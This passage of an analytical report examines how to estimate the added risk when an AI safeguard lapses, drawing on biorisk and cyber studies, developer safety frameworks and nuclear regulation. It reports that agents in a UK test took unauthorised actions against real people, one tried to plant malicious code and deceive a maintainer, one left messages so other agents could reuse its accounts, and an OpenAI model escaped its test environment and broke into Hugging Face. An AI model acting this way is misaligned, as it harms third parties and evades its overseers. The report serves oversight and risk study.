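*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. The method moves towards the behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. If one in ten prompts passes the first stage, and one in ten similar prompts passes each of the next two, the final probability is 1 in 1,000. The paper applies this to extremely long or repetitive answers, which are costly but not otherwise dangerous.

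Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested methods for doing this and found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and then training the model on them.

A larger problem is that all these estimates depend on which requests people send. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from another model's vocabulary and warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. A lapse could break both assumptions if attackers find out about it. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while large services handle billions of requests a day.

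### Attackers may gather at the gap

Most people who use an AI model are harmless, so the amount of traffic affected may say little about the number of attacks. In the worked example, the weakness reaches 20% of attempts, which gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ extra successes. Suppose instead that the 20% describes all traffic, and that every attacker has found the weak route:

10 × 0.004 × 30/365 × 1 = 3.3 × 10⁻³

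The added risk is five times as high, although the amount of affected traffic hasn't changed.

The possible error is larger when the weak route carries a smaller share of traffic. If that share is only 0.1%, a traffic-based estimate gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ extra successes. But if every attacker uses the weak route, the figure is again 3.3 × 10⁻³, a thousand times higher. Describing such a lapse as affecting "only 0.1% of requests" would be accurate but might reassure readers far too much.

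Attackers can also be rarer on the weak route than elsewhere. Suppose the route is open only to vetted business customers, who send 20% of all requests but make 1% of the attempts. The lapse then adds 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ successes, a twentieth of the original estimate. Vetting reduces the number of attackers but doesn't rule them out, since someone might steal a customer's login.

An overseer that doesn't know which attempts the weakness reached can assume it reached all of them. This gives an upper limit for the share of attempts affected, but the total number of attempts could still be higher if news of the weakness encouraged more people to try. A larger group of attackers may also include more skilled ones. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after release as the number of adversaries grows, so the scale of use can affect the chance of success as well as the attempt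 rate.

The developer may be able to narrow the range by checking accounts it has already banned. If known attackers used several products, their records might show whether they moved to the weakened one during the lapse. This check would miss attackers who used only the weakened product, especially if the broken safeguard was the one that should have flagged them.

### A test with no public users

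An AI system can harm people who have never used it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see what the models could do. No member of the public was using these agents.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

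This deployment had no public users, so runs or agent-hours are a better measure of its use. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates don't carry over to ordinary use, because the classifiers were missing and some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not finish the task by the intended route. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

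The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of runs assumes that each run starts afresh, which wasn't true here.

The rate can also differ between models. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. An overseer would therefore need separate agent-hour figures for each model, including hours at outside testing organisations. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices. It is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

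### What developers publish

Developers publish some useful counts, but in different units. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the unfiltered contractor traffic at about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people, according to The Next Web. An overseer can't work out the number of dangerous attempts from these figures. According to its transparency page, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. To turn that into a rate, an overseer would also need to know how much material Anthropic had checked.

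Williams and colleagues publish rates, such as how many times a model misused a tool per 100,000 replies. Their main study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, programmers' direct access to the models, and the coding product Codex. If a filter failed on some of this excluded traffic, the published rates might not describe that traffic.

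To estimate the share of attempts that a lapse reached, an overseer would need to ask the developer for:

- daily requests, users and agent-hours on the affected route, for each version of the model, with totals for the developer's other products;
- who could get access, how the developer vetted them, and whether outsiders could have discovered the gap;
- the number of suspected attackers on the affected route and elsewhere, with linked accounts grouped together;
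- the results of running the repaired safeguard over stored traffic, including how often it makes mistakes;
- which agents could reach the internet or other companies' systems, and which monitors were running;
- any use by employees, contractors or outside testers that the public figures leave out.

The developer could provide most of this without showing the overseer private conversations. But some records may no longer exist, especially if the developer deletes traffic quickly, so the overseer would need to set rules for keeping records before a lapse happens.

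## Published estimates of AI risk with and without safeguards

An overseer with good records might work out how many attempts a lapse affected. It would still need estimates of how often people try, how much the safeguard lowers their chance of success, and how much harm a success does. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 offer figures for some of these, three for epidemics and one for cyberattacks. None of the researchers set out to assess a lapse, so applying their figures to one requires care.

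### The effect of a whole bundle of safeguards

Only one of the four studies has figures both with and without safeguards. It is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which specialises in forecasting. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They put the same question to 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. These are the median expert's answers:

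| What the experts assumed | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the closest fit to the formula. The difference between them, 0.85 percentage points a year, corresponds to the product of the attempt rate, the rise in success probability and the harm, where "harm" means one epidemic of at least this size.

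The last row combines several safeguards. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, developers had to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and the major economies had to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The 0.85 points therefore can't be credited to any single safeguard, and AI developers don't control the DNA screening.

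The risk added when one safeguard fails depends on how well the others work without it. Suppose DNA screening alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.6%. Losing the AI measures would then add 0.2 percentage points. If screening alone achieved nothing, losing the AI measures would add the full 0.85 points. Both cases are hypothetical, but both are consistent with the table's figure of 0.4% with safeguards in place.

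If the whole bundle failed for 30 days, the added risk would be:

0.85 × 30/365 = 0.07 percentage points

That is about a 1 in 1,400 chance of an epidemic, or at least 70 expected deaths. This estimate assumes that risk builds up evenly over time, which is doubtful for attacks that take months to prepare.

A bigger problem is that the figure is for a hypothetical AI that has already enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. Applying it to a model that helps non-experts much less would greatly overstate the risk. The 0.3% in the first row is also an ordinary forecast for 2028, not the risk in a world without AI, so it already includes whatever AI and safeguards the experts expected by then.

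Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it already matched the top team of virologists. The experts could still be right about what would follow from such progress, but they underestimated its speed, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their numbers.

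### How many people would try

The survey lumps the terms of the formula together. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separates them for one threat, an epidemic started on purpose by one person or a very small group. His model, published by the research non-profit GovAI, has six parameters. For each of three groups of people he estimates how many there are (A), what share could make a virus in a laboratory (L), what share would get through without being stopped (O), and what share would try in a given year (R). The other two parameters are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (E) and the number of deaths if it does (D). The yearly risk of an epidemic is:

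risk = E × the sum over the three groups of (A × L × O × R)

Righetti compares today's baseline with a future in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan. Where two values appear below, the second is for that future:

| Group | People | Could make a virus | Would not be stopped | Would try, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
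| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 26% | 0.03, then 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 26% | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Righetti's tables label the fourth column as the share who would be caught, but his totals follow only if it is the share who would not be caught. He puts E at 20% in both cases. Multiplying these rounded values gives a yearly risk of 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with the more capable AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from his simulations.

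In the table, the small group of biologists, who need AI least, accounts for about three quarters of the baseline risk, while graduates account for 60% of the risk in the AI scenario. A safeguard that worked well against novices but poorly against trained biologists would therefore reduce today's risk only a little and the future risk much more.

Of the four studies, this is the best source for an attempt rate. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, multiplying A by R gives 2.6 attempts a year worldwide at baseline and 5.2 in the AI scenario. About 0.06% of attempts would lead to an epidemic at baseline and 0.22% in the AI scenario. Righetti doubled the attempt rate for the two less expert groups because people who know AI improves their chances may be more willing to try.

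A lapse that nobody outside the company notices would not lead extra people to make attempts. Keeping R at its baseline values and changing only L lowers the figure for the AI scenario from 1.1% to 0.7%, so a little under half of the increase depends on those extra people.

Righetti's second figure is for AI with no further safeguards, and he gives no figure for the same AI with working safeguards. The 0.9-point increase is therefore uplift, and it equals the effect of losing the safeguards only if working safeguards would have returned the risk to the baseline. On that generous assumption, losing them for 30 days would add 0.07 points, the same as in the survey. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates, because Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its results to help set several of his parameters.

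#### How uncertain the model is

Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline risk and 0.15% to 12.75% for the AI scenario. The second range is an 85-fold spread, about as wide as two of the NRC's colour bands. He considers the evidence strongest on the number of people in each group and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on how many people would want to cause an epidemic and whether what they made would spread.

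Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Estimates of the higher figure ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%. The reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Even so, some gave ranges for the same parameter that did not overlap.

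An overseer can also take the harm term from this model. Righetti estimates that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people on average, and he reports 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 in the AI scenario. But multiplying his probabilities by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 and 26,000. The reported figures appear to be the medians of his simulations, which are well below the averages when a few outcomes are enormous. An overseer calculating incremental risk would need the averages.

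In a further scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The risk of an epidemic then rises only a little more, to 1.3% a year, but the reported deaths climb to 52,000.

### How much an unprotected model helps a novice

Both of these studies rest on judgement about how much AI helps people in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

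The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. A statistical model that pooled the results estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by these figures gives 8.7%, with a range from 4.5% to 15.5%.

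Because the classifiers were off, the trial directly tested how much mid-2025 models could help novices without that protection. It did not directly measure the classifiers' effect, because the comparison group had no AI instead of the same models with the classifiers on. The difference between the two groups is still an upper limit on that effect, provided that a model with classifiers is at least as useful as no AI. In the formula, this limits the rise in success probability, but only for the laboratory part of an attack.

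The limit is loose because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

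The AI group did not make full use of the models. Two fifths of the group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better on the one task with enough successes to check. More skilled users might have gained more, but it is not clear that giving novices more of the same AI would have changed the result.

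#### Evidence since the trial

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 for comparison with later results. The main reviews do not yet include a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) lists the Active Site trial alongside laboratory trials with eight and ten participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, still relies on the Active Site trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory.

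Results were very different in tests done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and worked through problems, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models dated from about the same time as those in the Active Site trial, so the difference in results probably has less to do with AI progress than with the tasks, since a novice who gets an answer from AI still has to do lab work by hand.

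In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. If that was typical, the intact safeguards were preventing little of this kind of help, and switching them off would have added little risk. But it is hard to know how many of the participants' questions a developer would have wanted to block.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

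Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, FRI asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that most respondents overestimated both groups, and the AI group by much more:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
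| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the furthest off, even though they knew the most about the work. This could partly be luck, since there were only 17 of them, but it suggests that the 46 experts in the earlier survey may also have overestimated what novices can do with AI.

The respondents also forecast the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, caused by people deliberately or by accident. The median was 0.3%. A quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 65 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

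This is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so by April 2025, yet the median forecast a few months later was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, and the second question was slightly broader, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But people may well predict a bigger change in risk when they imagine a striking advance than they would accept after it happened.

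Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that AI helped more. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The estimate therefore rose by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who succeeded.

An overseer could use this to turn the trial's result into a rough figure for a lapse. The pooled estimate was that unprotected AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to 8.7%, which is 2.1 points:

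2.1 × 0.02 × 30/365 = 0.0035 percentage points

The added risk is about 1 in 29,000 for a month in which every leading developer's classifiers were off, a twentieth of the figure from the earlier survey. It would be about 1 in 7,000 at the top of the trial's range and zero at the bottom. The method is crude. The respondents probably took a better trial result as a sign of general AI progress, including progress that would lead more people to try, so the 0.02 reflects more than the effect of laboratory skill. The estimate also applies only to models like those of mid-2025.

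After seeing the results, the respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so they did not expect a large change soon. These predictions are not a good substitute for running the trial again, because most of the respondents had badly misjudged the first trial and AI had quickly exceeded the earlier survey's forecasts.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to leave some record of how often people attempt them, which should make the formula easier to fill in. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. The models cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success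 and the damage per success in dollars. These four factors supply every term of the formula except the exposure time and the share of attempts reached.

The researchers first estimated the baseline risk, when attackers have no useful AI, using data from police, security companies and past cases. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular problems from two sets of hacking tests. For the risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated these changes, discussed their estimates and revised them. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had an AI model play five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

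The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. Expected damage fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, so they lowered several factors a little, which had a large combined effect on the total. Part of the decrease may be an artefact of the experts' ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's and so excluded some of the most damaging outcomes, lowering the average.

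The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, such differences could make the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and offer the results as illustrations that other experts can criticise and improve.

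The models' method of calculating success is useful whatever numbers are used. An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at every step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 7.8%, two and a half times as high. If AI helps with only one step, the overall chance rises to 3.8%. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code may affect only one or two steps, so an overseer who assumed it blocked all the help AI could give an attacker would overestimate the risk added by its failure.

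The researchers also separate the rise in the chance of success from the rise in the number of attacks. The rise in the chance of success is the relevant one for a lapse that no outsider has noticed, but they report it as a ratio, and the formula uses a difference. Doubling adds one percentage point to a 1% chance and 30 points to a 30% chance.

In these models, attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, either because they got around the safeguards or because they modified an AI that anyone can download. As in Righetti's model, the comparison is between unprotected AI and no useful AI. Neither case matches the ordinary situation, in which safeguards work most of the time.

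### One safeguard at one company

| Study | Terms it can supply | What it compares | What a lapse would still require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 46 experts | Attempts, success and harm as one product | Very capable AI with and without a bundle of safeguards | The share due to one safeguard and one company |
| Six-parameter model | Attempt rate and harm | Very capable AI without new safeguards, and today's baseline | Success with safeguards working |
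| Laboratory trial | Upper limit on the rise in success | AI with classifiers off, and no AI | A group using protected AI |
| Nine cyber models | All but exposure time and share reached | Unprotected AI and no useful AI | Success with safeguards working, and figures firm enough to use |

The survey and the two sets of models concern AI in general, while a lapse usually concerns one company's product. Scaling the figures down by the company's share of users would be too simple, because a blocked attacker can switch to another company's model. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance of success with a company's unfiltered model and a 0.1% chance with the filtered one. Losing the filter adds 0.4 percentage points if every other model is well protected, but only 0.1 if another company's model would give the same attacker a 0.4% chance.

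A safeguard's value therefore depends partly on what other developers do, so it can change even if the safeguard doesn't. None of the four studies measures this effect. A safeguard's value also depends on the model. The July comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. Although the two models belong to the same generation, using one figure for both would produce an error of about half.

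The most direct remedy would be to repeat the laboratory trial with a third group using the same AI with its safeguards on. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much the safeguards affected novices' success in the laboratory, and a developer could test a single filter in the same way. However, the trial would have to be much larger. If the success rate were 6.6% with working safeguards and 8.7% without them, a trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the Active Site trial had 153 people in total.

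## Why the missing baseline makes the estimate so hard

Even a trial with thousands of people would show only how much one safeguard reduces attackers' success. To rate a lapse, an overseer also has to choose a baseline and estimate its risk. The incremental risk is the difference between two risks, so an error in the baseline makes the result wrong by the same amount.

### Three baselines for one lapse

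In the worked example, people make 10 attempts a year, the lapse lasts 30 days and affects a fifth of attempts, and 0.5% of attempts succeed while the safeguard is degraded. Suppose that 0.1% would succeed with every safeguard working, 0.05% with no AI at all, and 0.48% with a poorly protected model from a rival company. These figures are all invented.

| Baseline | Chance of success in the baseline | Difference from 0.5% | Expected extra successes |
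|---|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard working | 0.1% | 0.4 points | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No AI system | 0.05% | 0.45 points | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rival models available | 0.48% | 0.02 points | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The developer could report that the lapse added a 1 in 1,500 chance of an attack, or a 1 in 30,000 chance, and the arithmetic could be correct either way. An estimate measured against a no-AI baseline slightly overstates the risk added by a lapse, because it includes the help attackers get from the model even when its safeguards work.

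The rival figure assumes that every attacker who can't get an answer from this model goes to the other company. If only half of them do, the average chance of success with the safeguard working is 0.29%, and the lapse adds 0.21 points, about ten times as much as in the table. The true effect on the world probably lies between the two extremes, but finding it requires knowing how many blocked attackers switch.

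Comparison with rivals also makes sense only for misuse, where an attacker who uses one company's model doesn't need another's. The risks from agents that escape from different companies add up, so a competitor's weak containment doesn't reduce the risk a developer adds through its own.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic use rivals as a baseline

OpenAI compares its models with 2021 tools, and it also considers rivals when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of OpenAI leaders looks at which other companies have released equally dangerous models and how well those companies safeguard them.

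The framework also allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

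Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision soon after OpenAI published it. The provision may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic originally set itself an absolute standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this approach, arguing that the overall risk depends on what all developers do.

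Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. If it does so when it considers the industry-wide risk high, the July 2026 version of its policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small.

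Comparison with rivals can also make a company stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall reduction in risk, and to delaying its own work until it can. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether they can.

#### Pointing at each other

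*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of 12 companies and warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose two developers both switch off a filter, and attackers then have a 0.5% chance of success with either model, up from 0.1% with both filters on. Each developer can correctly report that its own missing filter adds no risk, because attackers could use the other model. Together, though, the two missing filters add 0.4 percentage points, or 0.04 successes a year at ten attempts a year.

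OpenAI's third condition offers some protection against this. If two companies each had to stay more protective than the other, they couldn't take turns lowering their standards. But a company without such a rule could still lower its own, and the rest could then lower theirs while staying slightly stricter. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet once a rival has already raised that risk, because relaxing safeguards further then makes less difference.

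A fixed limit on total risk would make the decline visible. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that companies often used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions for them.

The main reply is that one company's restraint may change very little. In the table, repairing the filter lowers the chance of success only from 0.5% to 0.48% if all the attackers switch to the rival. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote in February 2026 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also argued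 that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. To address this, OpenAI proposes shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

This is a serious argument about whether a company should stop developing AI, but a much weaker one about a filter left disconnected by mistake. Safeguards can be expensive (OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, according to Constantin), but a developer whose safeguard fails by accident had already decided to pay for it, so keeping it running would have required no new sacrifice.

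The baseline with every safeguard working is therefore the best of the three for rating a finding. With a rival baseline, a developer's rating could improve because a competitor became more careless. The NRC lets a finding's colour depend on how much backup equipment the plant has, but it doesn't give an operator a better colour because another company's plant is in worse condition. The rival figure is still useful for deciding how urgently to respond, since a lapse matters more to the public if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

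### What the nuclear baseline rests on

The NRC's choice of baseline would be little use without the data to calculate it. The failure rates in the NRC's risk model for each plant reflect the industry's current average performance.

Pooling data across plants makes a failure rate much easier to measure. If a generator fails 2 tests in 100 and staff test it once a month, it will fail about once in four years, which is too seldom to measure its failure rate. A hundred similar generators would fail about 24 tests in a single year. The typical statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so 24 failures give the rate to within about 20%. But pooling can hide differences between generators, so a badly maintained one may look average until it breaks.

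The NRC also studies events that could have led to an accident. In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk recommended analysing such events as they occurred, and an inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident reached a similar conclusion. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the resulting programme. A fault counts as a precursor if it added at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. An event such as a loss of grid power generally counts if it carried at least a 1 in a million probability of core damage. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if the figure reaches 1 in 1,000, and reports it to Congress.

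NRC rules require operators to report certain events and faults. An initial screening removes about 85% of these reports, and a national laboratory fully reviews about 100 to 200 each year. NRC staff have analysed more than 900 precursors, dating back to 1969.

These analyses cover everything that was wrong with the plant at the time, including overlapping faults, equipment out for planned maintenance, and problems that were nobody's fault. They therefore measure how close the plant came to an accident, while the rating of a finding covers only the effect of one mistake. The NRC also uses the results to correct its plant models, for example when an event reveals a shared cause of failure that a model had left out.

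This record gives the NRC many chances to notice when part of a model is wrong, though it doesn't prove that any plant's calculated core damage frequency is right. The record doesn't help with deliberate attacks, because the programme leaves out security-related reports.

### What AI developers don't have

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people seriously try to cause a catastrophe with an AI model. The estimates in the previous section rested largely on expert judgement, and we can learn little from the absence of disasters. If something hasn't happened in T years, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/T per year. Three years without a successful attack would therefore show only that the rate was probably below one a year. The worked example has 0.01 successes a year with the safeguards working, but three years without a success would also be consistent with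 a rate many times higher.

Records of safeguard failures are also scarce, and each company knows mainly about its own. Pooling the records would probably help less than it does for generators, because two companies' filters may have little in common.

The technology also changes too fast for old data to stay useful. A reactor may run for decades with much the same equipment, while a developer may replace its main model several times a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace of change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as a goal to build towards. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

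Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the model. The standards for safeguards change too. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then revised it four times by 8 July. Three of those revisions changed how it defines or applies a risk threshold. An overseer comparing a lapse with safeguards "working as intended" would have to check what the developer intended at the time.

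#### An "intact" safeguard that wasn't

The baseline also assumes that the other safeguards were working, which is sometimes false. When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, no monitoring was running on it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Someone assessing a weakness in the test environment the day before might reasonably have assumed that a monitor would catch an escape, and so used a baseline much less risky than the real one.

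OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. An overseer can test whether it meets that target, but passing once wouldn't show that the system still worked six months later.

A developer that overestimates its normal safeguard can miss that the safeguard's usual weakness is a more serious problem than the lapse. Suppose the developer in the worked example believes 0.1% of attempts succeed with the filter on, but a red team later finds that the true figure was 0.45%. The 30-day lapse then added only 0.05 percentage points, or 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ expected successes, an eighth of the original estimate. The increase is small only because nearly as many attempts would have succeeded with the filter on.

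Meanwhile, the weak filter itself added 0.35 points to every attempt, all year:

10 × 0.0035 = 0.035 expected successes a year

That is more than 50 times the original estimate for the lapse. An overseer should therefore assess the filter's ordinary weakness separately, by comparing its usual performance with what the developer intended. If the overseer used the filter's usual performance as the only baseline, developers with the worst safeguards would get the best ratings when those safeguards failed.

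### How one unknown widens the range

Suppose the overseer has measured everything in the worked example except the attempt rate, which could be anywhere from 1 to 100 a year. The result is proportional to the attempt rate, so it is just as uncertain:

| Attempts per year | Expected extra successes | Chance of an extra attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | About 1 in 1,500 |
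| 100 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | About 1 in 150 |

The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, a gap as wide as two of the NRC's tenfold colour bands. If an AI overseer used similar bands with limits at powers of ten, the same lapse could fall into any of three colours. The dispute over the generator in the nuclear example was about whether one extra day should move a finding across a boundary. The AI overseer could know exactly how long the lapse lasted and still not know which colour to choose.

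### Ranking lapses without the attempt rate

An overseer can still rank two lapses on the same route to harm, because the attempt rate and the harm per success cancel if neither lapse changed how often people tried:

risk of lapse 1 / risk of lapse 2 = (Δp₁ × T₁ × s₁) / (Δp₂ × T₂ × s₂)

As before, Δp is the rise in the chance of success, T is the exposure time and s is the share of attempts reached. The original lapse was 2.4 times as serious as the 10-day lapse in the earlier comparison, and the hundredfold uncertainty about the attempt rate doesn't change that ratio.

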